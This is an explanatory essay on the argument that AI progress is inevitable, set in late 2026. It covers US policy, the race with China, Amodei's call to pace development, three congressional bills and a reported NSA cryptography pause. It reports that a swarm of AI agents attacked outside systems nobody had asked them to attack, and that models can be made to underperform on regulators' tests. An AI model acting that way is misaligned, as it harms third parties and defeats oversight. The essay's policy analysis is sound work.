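American officials usually come closer to saying that AI progress isn't inevitable. At a summit in Paris in February 2025, Vice President JD Vance said that the AI future would not be "won by hand-wringing about safety" and warned that excessive regulation "could kill a transformative industry just as it's taking off". If regulation could kill the industry, its success isn't guaranteed. Vance was in effect arguing that regulation does more harm than good, which may be true of some rules and false of others. For example, making companies report accidents burdens them far less than making them stop training models.

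Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that on 29 September 2026 President Trump similarly vowed not to "stifle" a technology he expects to eclipse the Industrial Revolution. The same day, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed a one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump called "morally binding". They agreed to outside evaluators and independent board oversight, and Trump praised their "tremendous self-policing". Robles (2026) reports in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that Vance argued for working with AI companies instead of regulating them.

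The accord followed a run of alarming safety failures. Trump's adviser David Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility", while Anthropic's Dario Amodei called the accord only "a start". By early December, a White House group called the SI Force had given frontier developers until the end of the month to hire external safety auditors (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet*).

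In private the government has reportedly gone further. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, writes that the National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes for the US government, examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows. He says the administration has rejected or pulled back several, and compares the arrangement to "a secret regulatory regime". He doesn't name the models, so outsiders can't check his account. If he is right, the administration is already able to regulate AI, even though it publicly prefers not to.

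### For winning a race

People who want to beat China to advanced AI think somebody is bound to build it, but that the winner is still undecided. In a 2023 essay, "Why AI Will Save the World", Marc Andreessen wrote that the greatest risk of AI was Chinese global dominance, and he borrowed Ronald Reagan's Cold War strategy: "We win, they lose." "Winning the Race", the Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025, describes the opportunity as "ours to seize, or to lose".

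Vance sounded less sure in May 2025, when the columnist Ross Douthat asked whether the government could pause AI if it seemed to be getting out of control. Vance said he didn't know. He worried that China would not pause as well, and that Americans would end up "enslaved" to Chinese AI. This is the usual race argument, but Vance offered it as a doubt about a pause. Without evidence of what China would do, the argument supports about as much as that.

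Companies also cite the AI race when they ask for things that have little to do with safety. In March 2025 OpenAI told the White House that if Chinese developers could use any data they liked and American ones lost the right to train on copyrighted work, "the race for AI is effectively over". The New York Times and many authors were then suing OpenAI for copyright infringement. Later that year Anthropic agreed to pay authors $1.5 billion over pirated books, and a year after that it was, by Karpf's account, winning the race. The settlement shows that a leading company could survive a very large copyright bill, though it doesn't fully test OpenAI's claim because it didn't decide whether companies may train on books they have bought.

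The AI Now Institute, a New York research group critical of large technology companies, points to an earlier American AI race that turned out badly. In the 1980s, the Reagan administration spent a billion dollars on the Strategic Computing Initiative, partly because Americans feared that Japan would dominate AI. The initiative failed by its own standards. Japan's rival programme, the Fifth Generation project, also fell well short of its goals, so Japan had not been about to win. The comparison with China is imperfect because Chinese companies now have models only months behind the American ones, but the episode shows that governments can misjudge a rival's strength.

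Talk of a race can also help cause one, because governments that publicly say their rivals will never cooperate give those rivals a reason to race. The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026) reports that Trump did so in October, despite progress at a summit with Xi Jinping.

In July 2026, more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies urged the US government in an open letter to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) suggests that the United States could start alone, since a slowdown there would also hold back Chinese companies that copy American work. It would do less to slow what those companies can invent themselves.

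### For adapting

In May 2025 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told a conference that people wouldn't lose their jobs to AI but to somebody who uses AI. The next month Sam Altman wrote in "The Gentle Singularity", "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started." An event horizon is the boundary of a black hole, beyond which nothing can return. Dario Amodei had told Axios in May, "You can't just step in front of the train and stop it," but he thought people could steer it ten degrees away from where it was heading.

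Adapting to new technology is often good advice for one person. A bookkeeper can't stop accounting software from improving, so she had better learn to use it. It is worse advice for bookkeepers as a group, who could bargain with employers or lobby for a law. American film and television writers bargained in 2023. After a 148-day strike, they won a contract under which studios can't make them use AI and must tell them when material they are given came from it. The contract changed how their industry uses language models, though it didn't stop anyone from building them.

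Some people extend the inevitability argument from AI to the problems AI might solve. AI Now cites Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, who dismissed worries about the climate impact of data centres by saying that people aren't set up to coordinate on climate change. He thinks it would be better to build the data centres and let AI find an answer. Schmidt treats the failure to coordinate as inevitable and uses it to justify a bet on technology. But people would still need to coordinate if AI's answer involved building power lines across several countries or taxing carbon.

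### Critics who share the assumption

Some of the people most worried about AI also call it inevitable. Axios' *Anthropic's warning to the world* (2026) quotes Amodei's January essay, "The Adolescence of Technology", in which he described "a rite of passage, both turbulent and inevitable". He also wrote that the creation of powerful AI was "probably inevitable the instant humanity invented the transistor". He called the idea of stopping or even substantially slowing the technology "fundamentally untenable", because authoritarian countries would carry on if democracies stopped.

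AI Now argues that people who warn of extinction have done as much as anyone to speed the industry up, because their warnings make AI seem all-powerful, which attracts investors and encourages governments to race for it. In a famous precedent, the physicist Leo Szilard, who feared a German atom bomb, drafted a letter to President Roosevelt in 1939 that Albert Einstein signed. The letter helped start the American bomb programme, while Germany never came close to a bomb. Szilard later organised a petition against using the weapon on Japan without warning. But his fear was reasonable given what he knew in 1939, and a warning can be true even if it has bad effects.

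AI Now says that talk of artificial general intelligence adds "a veneer of inevitability" to the debate and gives governments an excuse to do nothing about the harm AI already causes. It says such talk also keeps investors funding data centres, because they will wait longer for profits if they think an enormous prize is near. This argument is persuasive, but AI Now's claims about the technology look much weaker now. It cited scholars who thought that large models could only remix what people had already made, and a survey in which 76% of AI researchers doubted that scaling up current methods would produce general intelligence. Since then, AI companies testing unreleased models have found mathematical weaknesses in encryption that human experts had missed.

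Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, explain that enthusiasts and alarmists sound alike because both have to believe that AI will transform society before they can argue about whether it will help or harm. The paper calls people who think this transformation is inevitable "transformationalists" and those who doubt it "skeptics". Each camp has a strong and a weak version, depending on how much risk of being wrong its members will accept. The two camps disagree mainly about whether intelligence can exist outside biology, how far ahead anyone can sensibly predict, and what path technology usually follows.

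A simple calculation shows why the path is so hard to settle from past data. Suppose one technology doubles in capability every year, while another starts the same way but has a ceiling of 1,000:

| Year | No ceiling | Ceiling of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 32 | 31 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 506 |
| 15 | 32,768 | 970 |

After five years the two curves are only about 3% apart, so the record could reasonably lead someone to expect either future. Airliner speeds roughly followed the second curve, rising greatly for decades and then stopping. Forecasters will expect AI to level off if they model it on airliners, and to keep improving if they model it on computer chips.

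Fisher and Severini think the transformationalists have the heavier burden of proof. They also argue that belief in transformation creates pressure to achieve it first, so predicting it can help bring it about. They seem to go too far in treating the dispute as philosophical rather than technical, because the performance of AI systems is also evidence. For example, a sceptic who said in 2025 that AI would never do original mathematics was wrong about what machines can do.

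### What opponents answer

Lovely replies to the inevitability argument that technology is "the product of deliberate human choices", and that people can influence the forces behind those choices. He concludes that no technology is inevitable, "not even something as tempting as AGI". Karpf agrees and explains how people might influence those forces. He thinks technology develops in whatever direction makes money, and that regulation changes what makes money by rewarding some uses and punishing others. Both are right that people have a choice, but people may not exercise it, and Karpf's view of the profit motive suggests that they won't unless governments act.

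In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, published a one-sentence "Statement on Superintelligence" to get governments to act. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus" that developers can do it safely and controllably, and "strong public buy-in". The signatories included the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak, Prince Harry and Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon.

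The signatories can accept that superintelligence will arrive and still want to set conditions on when. The statement doesn't specify who would judge whether there is a consensus or who would enforce the ban, and scientists might never agree about the safety of a system that nobody has built. The ban could therefore become permanent even though it includes conditions for lifting it, which some signatories would welcome and others presumably would not. The institute also commissioned a poll of 2,000 American adults, in which 64% said that nobody should develop superhuman AI until it is proven safe, or ever, and only 5% supported fast development with little regulation. An advocacy group chose the questions, but the wording alone probably doesn't explain such a wide gap.

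### Amodei changes his mind

In September 2026, Amodei called for slowing AI, which he had described as untenable eight months earlier. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gives two reasons. First, AI had begun to advance much faster since the summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors, a process known as recursive self-improvement. Second, a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked outside computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack, including those of the AI company Hugging Face. Amodei feared that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm could take over much of the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

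He proposed that AI companies let independent evaluators work inside them with much the same access as employees, and said Anthropic would do so whatever its rivals did. He wanted companies in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and on limits on the rate of "unchecked AI progress". The companies would need the government's help because some agreements between competitors are legally difficult. He also wanted democratic governments to seek an agreement with authoritarian ones, to the extent that they could verify it. Companies would keep training models but spend longer making them safe.

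Amodei still thinks the 2023 calls for a pause "made little sense". Models then were too weak to deceive anyone or to act coherently in the world, so he compares studying their safety to learning human psychology from bacteria. Current models are much more informative, and he thinks an extra year or two would greatly reduce the risk.

He is probably right about the experiments. But Congress could have used the time to create a regulator and train inspectors, who would now be at work.

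In his second essay, in November, Amodei says more about what people can control. He rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling "a set of grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster, arguing that the risk depends on how developers build it and how societies govern it. He asks for legislation that includes a speed limit on recursive self-improvement. *Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027* (Parekh, 2026) reports that Anthropic already uses a 14-day version internally. Mowshowitz complains that Amodei asserts, without really arguing for it, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job.

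Amodei, one of the best-informed people in the industry, still says that nobody can stop AI, but within a year he went from calling a substantial slowdown untenable to demanding one. Other companies have some reason to be suspicious, since his company would benefit if everyone slowed down while it was ahead. Even so, forecasts of AI have to allow for developers changing their minds, rather than treat their choices as fixed.

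### Three bills in Congress

By 4 December 2026, members of Congress had proposed three serious bills on frontier AI. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. Hashim and colleagues compare them:

| Bill | Main sponsors | Who tests the models | Main power |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Lori Trahan | Independent organisations | Blocking dangerous models, without binding federal safety standards |
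| MONITOR Act | Adam Schiff | Independent organisations | Approving each advanced model before release |
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy | Government evaluators inside companies | Setting safety standards and limiting the pace of development |

The SAFE AI Act is the only one that directly addresses the speed of AI development. The draft would let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal body that tests AI, require companies to stay within "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" or on the inputs to development. The Center could also require "specified levels of meaningful human oversight", which Hashim reads as a power to ban fully automated AI research.

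Such limits would be hard to write. A regulator could measure capabilities with tests, but developers can tune a model to a test or make it underperform. Inputs such as computing power are easier to measure, but because algorithms keep improving, the regulator would have to keep lowering the limit to hold progress steady.

The sponsors reject the idea that companies should set the pace. "No industry gets to police itself," Jacobs said in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), a press release from her office. Less than two months earlier, Trump had praised the industry for policing itself. In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, Schiff (2026) points out that Congress left social media companies to regulate themselves, and he thinks that approach failed.

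The biggest weakness of the SAFE AI Act is its timetable. The commerce secretary could issue emergency orders almost at once, but most of the other measures would take 18 months to start. Even if the bill became law today, they would not apply until June 2028, long after the six to twelve months that Amodei worried about. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* had already compared political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes all day to say hello.

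The bill also has only one Republican sponsor, Maloy. Democrats take control of both houses in January, which should help, but unpassed bills expire when the new Congress begins, so the sponsors will have to reintroduce it. They would then need Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in both houses. Senator Bernie Sanders has gone much further, calling on Congress to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence, according to Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026).

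### The NSA and code-breaking

The US government may already have tried to slow one kind of AI research. VandeHei reports that in 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the NSA they were making unexpectedly fast progress on mathematics that could help break encryption. They had not broken it, but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power.

According to *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026), the New York Times reported on 3 December that the NSA had made this request to the two leading companies some weeks earlier. Any further research was to go to a small team that would coordinate closely with the NSA. VandeHei also reports a request to pause and says it is unclear whether every company complied. Intelligence officials feared, among other things, that China would steal the results. But the NSA has disputed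 these reports (Barrett, 2026, *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*), and the newspapers relied on unnamed sources, so it isn't certain what the agency asked for.

On 5 December Anthropic and OpenAI announced in a joint statement that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the encryption that protects the internet. The companies named no algorithms, kept their methods secret and said there was no immediate threat to the public. Newer standards, designed to withstand quantum computers, were not affected, and both companies brought their own switch to those standards forward to the first half of 2027. They had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop attacks, but they did not announce a pause.

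Shafi Goldwasser, a Turing Award-winning cryptographer, argued that month for careful disclosure but against slowing the research. She wrote that nobody can assume such discoveries will stay inside one country or a few laboratories. This is a much narrower version of the inevitability argument than usual, because she was writing about a kind of discovery that several groups are already close to making.

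Two discoveries in cryptography stayed secret for years. In 1973 Clifford Cocks, a mathematician at the British intelligence agency GCHQ, worked out a way for strangers to exchange secret messages without first sharing a key. GCHQ kept it secret, and three researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology invented the same method, now called RSA, in 1977. In 1974 researchers at IBM discovered a powerful way of attacking codes, called differential cryptanalysis, and kept quiet about it after discussions with the NSA. Two Israeli cryptographers published it about 16 years later. Anthropic and OpenAI found their weaknesses within months of each other, so such secrets may now last a much shorter time.

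Whether even a short delay is useful depends on three periods, which the cryptographer Michele Mosca put into a simple rule. Let *x* be how long data must stay secret, *y* how long it will take to replace the encryption, and *z* how long it will be until somebody can break it. There is a problem if

*x* + *y* > *z*

If a hospital's medical records must stay private for ten years and it needs three years to replace its encryption, some records could be exposed by an attack that arrives in less than 13 years. Delaying the attack by a year helps as much as replacing the encryption a year earlier. Spies can also record encrypted messages today and read them once they have a method. New encryption can't protect messages they have already collected, but a delay means the secrets will be older when spies can read them.

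A pause therefore helps if it increases *z*, and Goldwasser and the officials disagree about whether it would. If China's quickest route to an attack is to steal one from an American company, stopping the work leaves nothing to steal. If Chinese researchers would find the attack themselves at about the same time, the pause achieves little, and Americans lose the chance to learn which of their own systems are weak. Goldwasser's argument seems stronger for the mathematics in general, since cryptographers need to attack new standards before they can trust them. The officials have a better case for restricting a finished attack to a few people, because once published it would be as easy to copy as PGP was.

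This case is easier than slowing AI as a whole. Very few companies are involved, and the time would obviously go to installing the new encryption standards, which already exist. Amodei's objection to a pause in 2023 was that it was unclear what to do with the time. In early December, the NSA publicly urged "immediate" action on the standards, sooner than the companies had expected.

### Whether people come to like what they can't avoid

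If people think AI is unavoidable, they may talk themselves into liking it. In a study published in 2002, the psychologists Aaron Kay, Maria Jimenez and John Jost surveyed 288 Democrats, Republicans and people with no party just before the 2000 presidential election. Different people read different forecasts of how likely George W. Bush or Al Gore was to win, then rated how desirable each presidency would be. Partisans on both sides liked a candidate more when they thought he was more likely to win, even if he was their opponent, but people with no party did not.

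In the second experiment, about 200 students read that their university might raise or cut its fees. When the possible change was large, they minded a rise less if it seemed likely, and wanted a cut less if it seemed unlikely. The effect appeared only among people who had something to lose or gain. Such people would include most workers whose jobs AI might change.

Kristin Laurin, a psychologist at the University of British Columbia, tested the idea outside the laboratory in 2018 by asking people for their views just before and just after a change took effect. San Franciscans became more favourable to a ban on selling plastic water bottles on city property once it began. Before Ontario banned smoking in parks and on restaurant patios, smokers said they did about 15% of their smoking in those places. After the ban, they recalled having done only about 8% there, as if to persuade themselves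 that they hadn't lost much. In a survey of more than 600 Americans, people felt better about Donald Trump's presidency just after his inauguration in 2017 than just before.

In each case everyone already knew the change was coming, but opinions moved when it arrived. This suggests that a prediction about AI in ten years will do less to win people over than AI they already have to live with. Two of Laurin's three examples were restrictions, so a law that limits AI could also become more popular once it is in force.

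Telling people that something will probably happen can also backfire. In 2012 Laurin, Kay and Gavan Fitzsimons had people read that lower speed limits in cities would save lives. Those who read that the government had definitely decided to lower the limits were more favourable than a comparison group that read nothing about a decision, while those who read that it would probably lower them were less favourable than that group. People seem to accept a restriction once they can't escape it, but resent it while they might still prevent it.

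None of these experiments was about AI, and most of them measured opinions within minutes or days. American polls don't suggest that people have accepted AI. In October 2026 a poll by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC found that most adults think AI is developing too fast. Newsweek cites a Quinnipiac poll in which more than half of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, 74% said they didn't trust the leaders of AI companies, and 91% wanted safety guardrails. It is easy to support "guardrails" when nobody mentions their drawbacks, so the last figure is weak evidence of support for any particular bill. But most Americans still want AI to slow down after years of hearing that it is inevitable, and if Laurin and her colleagues are right, that may be because people think a slowdown is still possible.
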